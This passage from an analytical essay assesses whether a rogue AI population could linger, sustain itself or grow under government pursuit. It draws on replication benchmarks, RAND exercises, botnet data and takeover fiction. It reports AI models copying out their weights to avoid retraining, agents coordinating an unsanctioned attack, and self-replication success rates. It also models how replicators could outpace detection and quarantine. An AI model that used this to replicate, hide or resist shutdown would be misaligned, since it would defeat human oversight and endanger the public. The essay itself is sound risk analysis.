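False alarms would be a serious problem even for a good detector. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million AI agents are at work and ten are rogue. A detector that catches 90 percent of the rogue agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would find nine rogue agents and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. If investigators put every flagged agent through a second, independent test of the same quality, about eight rogue agents and 100 innocent ones would remain, so about one in 13 of the remaining agents would be rogue.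 Investigators could check that many by hand, but the second test would narrow the list this much only if it made different mistakes from the first. If both tests flagged unusually thorough work, for example, they would mostly flag the same innocent agents.

### Survival against limited effort

According to premise 4, a rogue AI population would face pursuit no more effective than the pursuit that outlawed organizations have survived. States have usually limited that pursuit. Mexico released Ovidio Guzmán in 2019 because holding him would have led to more deaths than the government would accept. The countries that want Russia's ransomware operators have been unwilling to seize them by force. If groups survive mainly because states limit their pursuit, their record is weak evidence about what would happen to an enemy that states were determined to eliminate.

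States have sometimes gone much further. Sri Lanka had fought the Tamil Tigers since 1983, and by the 2000s they held territory and had a small navy and a few light aircraft. The army destroyed the Tigers in an all-out offensive that ended in May 2009. A United Nations panel later said that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died in the final months, a figure the government rejected. In El Salvador, gangs dominated many neighbourhoods until the government suspended basic legal rights in March 2022 and arrested more than 80,000 people within about three years. Human rights groups documented deaths in custody and many arrests of people with no connection to the gangs.

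But states that try hard do not always succeed. The United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan at the peak of its deployment and still lost to the Taliban, who had a haven in Pakistan that American ground forces could not occupy. So some groups have survived very determined pursuit, though fewer than a list of long-lived groups suggests.

A simple model shows why a state may stop before a group is gone. Finding one more member tends to get harder as a group shrinks, because the remaining members leave fewer tracks. Suppose that when *n* members remain, finding the next one costs *k*/*n*, and that catching a member prevents harm worth *h* to the state. The state stops when the cost equals the benefit, which leaves

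*n* = *k* / *h*

members at large. If *k* is $100 million and *h* is $1 million, the state gives up with 100 members remaining. If it values each capture at $20 million, it continues until only five remain.

For a human group, *h* often falls as the group shrinks, since a few fugitives in the jungle can no longer threaten the capital. A rogue AI could be different because one surviving copy might rebuild the whole population. A government that believed this would have reason to keep searching for the last copy, almost regardless of the effort or expense. It would also face fewer moral limits, and other governments might help because the AI threatened them too.

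However, *h* depends on what officials believe. A small population that quietly paid for its computing and harmed nobody might get less attention than a ransomware gang. Some governments might want to capture the model for themselves. Even officials who took the threat seriously might refuse to shut down data centres that hospitals and banks also used.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how American officials might respond to a rogue AI attack. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the president's most senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them senior enough to have attended real meetings of this kind as principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.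 The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts.

In the first half, a huge cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, without saying what they wanted.

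The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week might have ruined the response to the real attacker. A delay in identifying the attacker is realistic, given how long OpenAI took to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

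Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But all four groups doubted the government could shut down dangerous machines on a large scale. They did not know which systems were in use or which were most at risk. They would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and operated the machines, and there was no plan for getting it. In one exercise, participants pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and computer networks that officials would use to coordinate. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some participants wanted civilians to help destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

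The AI was silent, so participants had to guess its motives. They wanted experts to analyse its psychology, a way to communicate with it, and captured copies to study. Every group tried to attack the AI but was unsure how, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but the scenario assumed that the AI had already spread around the world. The exercises therefore provide little evidence about whether a rogue AI could get that far. They are better evidence that a government's response would be delayed, since even experienced officials lacked the information and plans they needed. However, participants had only two hours, and a real government would have more time and many more staff.

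### Electromagnetic pulses, internet shutdowns and hunter AI

Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the exercises, examined some of the most drastic responses in a RAND paper published that November, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). He considers an AI that has spread or is about to spread worldwide and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. He looks for options with global reach that the United States could use alone and at short notice.

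The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, and Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the AI's computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold and data centres may have similar protection. The pulse would probably do more damage to power grids, which people also need, than to the computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer thinks this option is extremely unlikely to be worthwhile.

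The second option is to shut down the internet so that the AI can't copy itself or coordinate, but no single switch can do this. The government could try to take control of the large companies that direct traffic between networks, but most of them are probably outside the United States. It could more easily disable the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organizations that run them are American. Local copies of the records would keep many sites working for about a day, and a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points would slow traffic, but there are more than a thousand of them, and large companies also have private cables. These methods would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without using the internet.

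Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other AI. One kind of program, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt for the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it. These hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to make do with whatever computing power it could find. But a hunter under tight human control might be too limited to defeat the rogue AI, and one with more freedom might itself escape control. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative.

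He concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together in advance and focus on prevention. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends stronger protection for model weights.

These findings support premise 4 only for the extreme case that Vermeer chose. Stopping a population of a few dozen cells would not require nuclear explosions or a global shutdown. Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which could stop a cell once the authorities knew where it was. If Wijk's cells were in a dozen countries, though, the authorities in all of them would have to be willing to act.

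## The capability needed to linger, to sustain itself and to grow

A rogue AI population with cells in a dozen countries would need far more skill than one copy running on a forgotten server. The evidence for the two cases also differs greatly, so this section treats lingering, self-sustainment and growth as separate levels of success.

A population lingers if a few copies keep running and nobody who could stop them notices. They don't need to earn money, because the machines' owners pay for the electricity. A population sustains itself if it earns enough to cover its costs and replaces the copies it loses while the authorities are hunting it. Growth here means gaining computing power fast enough to become significant compared with legitimate AI developers, so going from five copies to ten would not count.

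Human groups have reached comparable levels. Shining Path's remnant lingered in the coca valleys in the 1990s, the FARC sustained itself for half a century, and the Taliban grew until they took Kabul.

### Tests of the separate steps

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test four abilities: obtaining resources, copying model weights off the systems that store them, installing them on new computers, and staying on those computers for long periods. AISI tested seven frontier models. The models did well at obtaining compute, but struggled to install copies on it, keep their access, and pass identity checks.

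The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 6.7 percent of them has a 50 percent chance of passing. Repeated failure does little harm when an agent is practising in private, but each failed attempt to rent a server under a false name gives the server company another chance to notice.

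AISI also warned that a model that can do each task separately might still fail to do them in sequence. If each of four steps independently succeeds 60 percent of the time, all four succeed only 13 percent of the time.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that success in AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, though AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Other researchers have provoked such attempts. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

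Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on how well they support claims about loss of control. Only two dealt with autonomous replication, and their findings pointed in opposite directions, so the reviewers rated the evidence "Speculative". The review covered only systems available up to mid-2025, and later tests have gone further. The reviewers also found that none of the 19 studies earned the top mark for resembling real conditions, and that for the most dangerous abilities perhaps no responsible study could. Newer models do not solve this problem, because a realistic test of survival would still require releasing a self-copying agent on the internet, having the police pursue it and recording how long it lasted.

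### From a break-in to a working copy

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. An agent started on one computer and had to break into another, copy an AI model onto it and get the copy running. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table shows some results for the first target. Some models often refused the task, so the table gives success rates both excluding and including refusals.

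| Model | Released | Successes in runs without a refusal | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | not given | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
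| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | not given | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models, including Opus 4.6, had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead of copying themselves. A population that began this way would be much less capable after one generation, because the copies would be Qwen. Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. Their refusals are a weak safeguard, since anyone who holds open weights can train the refusals away.

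The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from successful copies, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9 percent of runs against a second target and 6 percent against a third. Combined with its success rate against the first target, this gives about a one in a thousand chance of completing a chain of three. But in a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, following a single instruction, spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

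A low success rate matters less to an agent that can keep trying. Suppose each attempt produces a copy with chance *p* and leads defenders to the agent with chance *d*. On average the agent makes 1/*d* attempts before they catch it, and so leaves

copies per agent = *p* / *d*

The population grows only if *p*, the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds, is larger than *d*, the share in which defenders catch it. At a 6 percent success rate, the population would grow only if defenders caught the agent in fewer than 6 percent of its attempts. At 81 percent, it could grow even if the agent were caught far more often. Nobody was trying to catch the agents in these experiments, so the results give an estimate of *p* under easy conditions but no estimate of *d*.

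Air and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were easy. Each target had one simple flaw, had none of the defences that companies normally use, and stored login details in a place where real applications rarely keep them. The instructions specified which machine to attack. The target also needed graphics chips with enough memory for the model, which few computers on the internet have. The researchers think that finding and getting into such machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a laboratory.

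Defenders would also be slow. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. The agent's advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because an owner is more likely to notice a stranger using his most expensive chips than one reading his files.

Despite the rising scores, AI companies now give replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects releases, and that Anthropic dropped it from the thresholds that trigger one of its higher levels of protection.

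### Small models on cheap devices

A rogue AI population that could run on household devices would not need data-centre chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic suggesting that small models may be months away from copying themselves across gadgets such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will be able to do this by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate. They expect such a population to grow slowly, doubling over a period of days, but to be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off.

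The experiments tested two parts of the process separately. In one, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Passing notes from one generation to the next raised its success rate from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. In the other, an agent had to spread across eight simulated Android devices through an entry point the researchers had left open. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model of more than a terabyte, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

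But GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. No other open model completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it, so none of the models small enough for the devices could spread by itself. The small models were able to ask a larger one for help, but they did not do so usefully.

The team also showed how slowly a model runs on such hardware. They ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) across fifteen television boxes costing about $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate an agent would need about 30 days to write a million tokens, which one long task can easily use. The copy would also be fragile, because each box held a different part of the model and all fifteen had to keep working. If each box had a 5 percent chance of going offline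 on a given day, there would be a 46 percent chance (0.95¹⁵) that all fifteen stayed online that day.

The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, has infected more than two million machines, mostly television boxes. According to Centrum.cz, Anthropic estimates that a botnet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of an AI model, but would have no more total computing power than about 40 H100 chips. Wijk assumed that a single copy of a frontier model would need 160 of those chips.

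La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) gives a rare figure for how well pursuit works against such networks. When internet providers quarantined customers whose devices carried Mirai, an earlier botnet, 92 percent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 percent when customers got no warning. If a replicator lost copies at the first rate, the survivors would have to grow 12.5-fold in 14 days to keep the population constant, which means doubling at least every 3.8 days. At the second rate, they would have to double at least every 7.2 days.

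Both thresholds are close to what the experiments suggest. Centrum.cz reports that a smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get a copy running and a larger one took 71 to 150 hours. If every copy made another without failure or delay, the larger model would double every three to six days. It would add copies faster than the slower clean-up removed them, but in most cases not faster than the faster one did. Real replicators would often fail and would first have to find their victims, so the margin would be smaller. However, many providers would never quarantine anyone, which would help the replicators.

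*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) presents the threat as less novel than it seems, because ordinary malware has run on neglected devices for years. Zhou and Freeman's replicator would differ mainly in its ability to figure out unfamiliar devices on its own. If manufacturers fixed one type of host, that ability could help it find another.

### Earning a living and resisting a defender

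A copy of Qwen3.6-27B can run on one data-centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, so it would have to earn roughly $730 to $1,460 a month. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs. Few people would make much in four days either, and the test provides little evidence about theft or extortion. Still, a self-sustaining population would need months of steady income, and no published test comes close to showing that AIs can earn it.

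The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by a large international group of experts, concluded in February that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving at relevant ones such as autonomous operation.

Criminals have already built an AI agent meant to sustain itself with its victims' resources. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes the agent, which the security company Symantec caught in a honeypot, a decoy system that invites attacks. Its operators authorized it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It looked for poorly protected AI systems, used them to mine cryptocurrency at the owners' expense, and searched for more. Symantec thought the design allowed each break-in to pay for the next. Nobody knows how many victims it had. It was a tool rather than a rogue population, because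 human operators had launched it and stood to collect the money.

The agent's security was also poor. It gave its full instructions to the honeypot, like a courier handing a gang's plans to the first undercover officer he met. A rogue population whose agents did this with every new machine would reveal its secrets to the first honeypot they reached.

AI agents' attack skills are improving faster than their demonstrated survival skills. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest simulated attack on a company network. The simulation had taken five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The result makes it much more plausible that an agent could break into a well-run organization. But no human team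 was defending the network, so the result doesn't show that an agent could remain inside after someone started looking for it.

### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far that AI agents can organize themselves without permission. METR found that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, or nearly 60 per agent. About 700 of them joined the attack, compared with the 194 active affiliates that LockBit's administrator had spent years recruiting.

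The agents had unusually favourable conditions for cooperating. They were all working on one evaluation, and METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how its scorer worked. A rogue population would have no evaluation to give it a common purpose. The board that let the agents cooperate would also have been a serious weakness under pursuit, because investigators could read the agents' messages, much as police read those of EncroChat's customers.

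In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) uses the attack to distinguish four things that people call "rogue AI": breaking into a system, breaking out of the system meant to contain the agent, escaping fully, and infiltrating an organization from inside. He says the first two have happened and the last two remain hypothetical. To survive pursuit, an agent would need to do at least one of the last two, because an agent that stays on its developer's machines without hiding stops running once the developer notices it.

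The agents went unidentified until a week after the attack, but they had not outlasted a search, since for most of that time nobody knew whom to search for. They also didn't have to pay for anything, because OpenAI's evaluation supplied their computing power. The incident is therefore some evidence that agents could linger inside a company with weak monitoring, but not that they could sustain themselves outside one.

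METR had reached a similar judgement about agents inside AI companies before the attack. According to Vermes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have kept a sizeable rogue deployment going against a high-priority effort to shut it down, but expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

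### The levels and the four means

The next table sets the three levels against the four ways human groups survive. "None" in the evidence column means no public evidence from an AI system.

| Level | Means | Task | Similar human skill | Best current evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linger | Haven | Run on a machine whose owner does not notice | System administrator | Small model set up on 8 of 9 hardware types (Zhou and Freeman) | Getting in and staying without help |
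| Linger | Laundering | Use computing that someone else pays for | Petty thief | Symantec's criminal agent (TechRadar) | An agent doing this with no operator |
| Linger | Corruption | Keep one person from reporting it | Confidence trickster | False identities in the Mythos 5 incident, which failed | A person who knowingly stays silent |
| Linger | Redundancy | Keep a second working copy | IT technician | Copies in 33% of runs by a small open model (Air and colleagues) | Copying past real defences |
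| Sustain | Haven | Find new hosts as old ones close | Quartermaster of a guerrilla band | Three machines in under three hours, all chosen by researchers (Air and colleagues) | Finding suitable hosts alone |
| Sustain | Laundering | Earn more than the copies cost and pay sellers | Owner of a small business | No earnings in four runs (80,000 Hours) | Steady income and reliable identities |
| Sustain | Corruption | Keep helpers loyal for months | Handler of informants | Persuasion of strangers at low stakes | A lasting illegal relationship |
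| Sustain | Redundancy | Replace losses without sharing one flaw | Operations manager | Eight simulated devices in 4 of 5 trials (Tom's Hardware) | Replacement while pursuers respond |
| Grow | Haven | Hold thousands of data-centre chips | Diplomat | None | A host that will not seize the weights |
| Grow | Laundering | Spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Finance director | None | Nearly everything |
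| Grow | Corruption | Protect large sites and purchases | Political fixer | None | Influence over officials |
| Grow | Redundancy | Coordinate many copies and train better ones | Head of a research laboratory | About 700 agents joining one attack (METR) | Common aims under pursuit, and compute for training |

The first four tasks mostly call for ordinary technical competence. Ngo thought most people could do the sort of tasks involved in buying compute, but conceded the point when Greenblatt replied that independent replication would take a decent, though not outstanding, software engineer. The AI population would have to succeed at the next four tasks repeatedly, against people who adapt, which is the kind of work current models are weakest at. Failure at any one of these four could be enough to end the population.

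### How much a rogue population could matter

People in this debate disagree about whether a rogue AI population could ever matter when companies have vastly more computing power, but few deny that one might linger.

Ngo doubted that agents in hiding could keep pace with AI companies on far less compute, and adding agents would make them easier to find. A formula shows how fast a rogue population would have to grow. If its computing power doubles every *d* months and the developers' every *D* months, the time it takes to go from a share *s*₀ of their computing power to a larger share *s*₁ is

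months needed = log₂(*s*₁/*s*₀) / (1/*d* − 1/*D*)

As an invented example, suppose the developers have 10 million chips and double that number every nine months, while the rogue population starts with 1,000 chips, or 0.01 percent of the developers' total. The population would reach 1 percent in about ten years if it doubled every six months, and in seven and a half months if it doubled every month. If it doubled every twelve months, its share would shrink and never reach 1 percent. A network of television boxes with the computing power of 40 chips would start at 0.0004 percent.

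Money is another limit. Renting 100,000 chips, or one percent of 10 million, would cost $876 million a year at Segerie's price of one dollar per chip per hour. Chainalysis estimates that ransomware victims paid a total of $820 million in 2025. An AI population that rented its chips would therefore need to take in more than the whole ransomware trade, while competing with ordinary criminals for the same victims. It could avoid the bill by stealing computing power, but owners would be unlikely to overlook the loss of 100,000 chips.

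Greenblatt accepted that rogue agents would probably fall behind in normal conditions. He worried that people might one day want to slow AI development because it had become too dangerous, and that rogue AIs would not take part. If development halted completely, 1/*D* in the formula would be zero, and the population that doubled every twelve months, which had been falling behind, would reach 1 percent in less than seven years. He added that human AI projects are easier to track and close because they need employees, whereas rogue AIs would supply their own skilled labour.

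Ngo replied that if governments could coordinate on a large slowdown, they could also coordinate on cutting rogue agents off from compute. Greenblatt agreed that this would reduce the risk but thought cutting them off fully might be considerably harder than slowing the companies down. He guessed that having quite powerful AIs at large might make a serious slowdown 20 percent less likely to work. If he meant a relative reduction, a 50 percent chance of success would fall to 40 percent. He also thought a full defence might require measures organizations would refuse to take, such as releasing huge numbers of controlled agents that broke the law to use up spare computing power, an idea much like Vermeer's "digital vermin".

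Running a model takes few chips, so during a slowdown some rogue copies could probably survive in places that inspectors missed. Training a better model could take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, by Barnett's figures, and inspectors enforcing a slowdown agreement would need to look for clusters of that size. The inspections that held back companies would therefore also keep rogue AIs from training better models, which is the most dangerous thing they could do.

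That protection would weaken over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, as Barnett's sources estimate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in one to four years. A slowdown would probably reduce the pace, since much of the gain comes from researchers who would have stopped work. But Greenblatt's argument is much stronger for a long slowdown than for a short one, and it requires only that the population sustain itself, not that it has already grown large.

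### Scenarios of uncontrolled replication

Several writers have imagined how such a population might develop, most of them to make a possibility vivid. Their stories are not forecasts based on measured trends, but comparing them is useful, mainly because each relies on different assumptions.

| Scenario | How the AI gets loose | What follows | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern Branwen, 2022) | Escapes unnoticed and takes over a billion devices through one software bug | Retrains itself and defeats humanity within a month | Scattered devices can train a far stronger model; shutting down the internet fails |
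| *AI and Leviathan* (Samuel Hammond, 2023) | Weak agents leak and spread like malware | States restrict computing and networks; rogue AIs remain one problem among many | Limits on data and compute delay superintelligence, so institutions have time to adapt |
| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (Gabriel Mukobi, 2024) | Escapes from a leading developer, which announces it | Scams, threats and attacks on infrastructure, then demands to the US president within days | The first AI to escape is already very capable |
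| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (Joshua Clymer, 2025) | Slips out through an insecure cloud server, unnoticed | Copies outside work with the original inside the company and release engineered diseases | The AI keeps improving on the developer's own computers; people carry out its laboratory work |

The stories with the worst outcomes assume away the compute problem. Clymer's AI never has to build a rival to its developer, because the developer keeps improving it. Branwen's AI gains a billion devices at once, and they work together well enough to train a new model. The experiment with fifteen television boxes suggests how hard that would be on ordinary hardware, although many of the devices in his story would be much more powerful. Hammond keeps the limits on compute, and his rogue AIs achieve much less.

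The other three stories also skip the years of minor problems that human outlaws face. Their AIs soon threaten whole countries and have no serious trouble with unpaid bills, informers or quarrels between copies. That could be realistic for an AI far more capable than any person, but it makes these stories poor guides to the middle level, where a population has to sustain itself.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) pays much more attention to that level. It branches off from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, and supposes that a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026. People launch copies, some carelessly and others on purpose, and give them starting money in cryptocurrency. By November 2026, about 100,000 rogue instances are running. Of these, 70 percent try to earn money, 20 percent carry out cyberwarfare, 3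 percent have destructive goals and the rest have a mix of other aims. Governments pursue the most harmful first, because eliminating all of them would mean closing most of the world's data centres.

The population reaches about a million in early 2027, after weights leak from a stronger model. A cloud provider, or one of its employees, realizes what is running on its machines. Reporting it would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so they copy the weights and sell access instead. This is the most realistic detail in any of the scenarios, since it needs only an ordinary person with a financial reason to stay silent. Paying providers who come forward could be a cheap countermeasure.

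Growth from 100 instances in June to 100,000 in November would be very fast. The population would have to double every fifteen days while being pursued, with most instances paying for their own computing. The hardware needed would depend on the size of the model and how many tokens each agent used. Wijk estimates that twenty servers, with 160 chips in total, produce about 15,000 tokens a second. If each agent used 50 tokens a second, that cluster could run 300 agents, and 100,000 agents would need 333 clusters, or about 53,000 chips. Agents running on small open models would need far fewer.

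November 2026 has passed without public evidence of anything on this scale. In October Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical, and 100,000 agents trying to make money would have been hard to miss. The scenario was at least too early, and it may have been wrong about how easily agents can support themselves. However, Ånestrand's definition is broad enough to include agents that still send money to the people who launched them, provided those people can no longer control them. Symantec's criminal agent would belong in his largest category if its operators lost the ability to switch it off.
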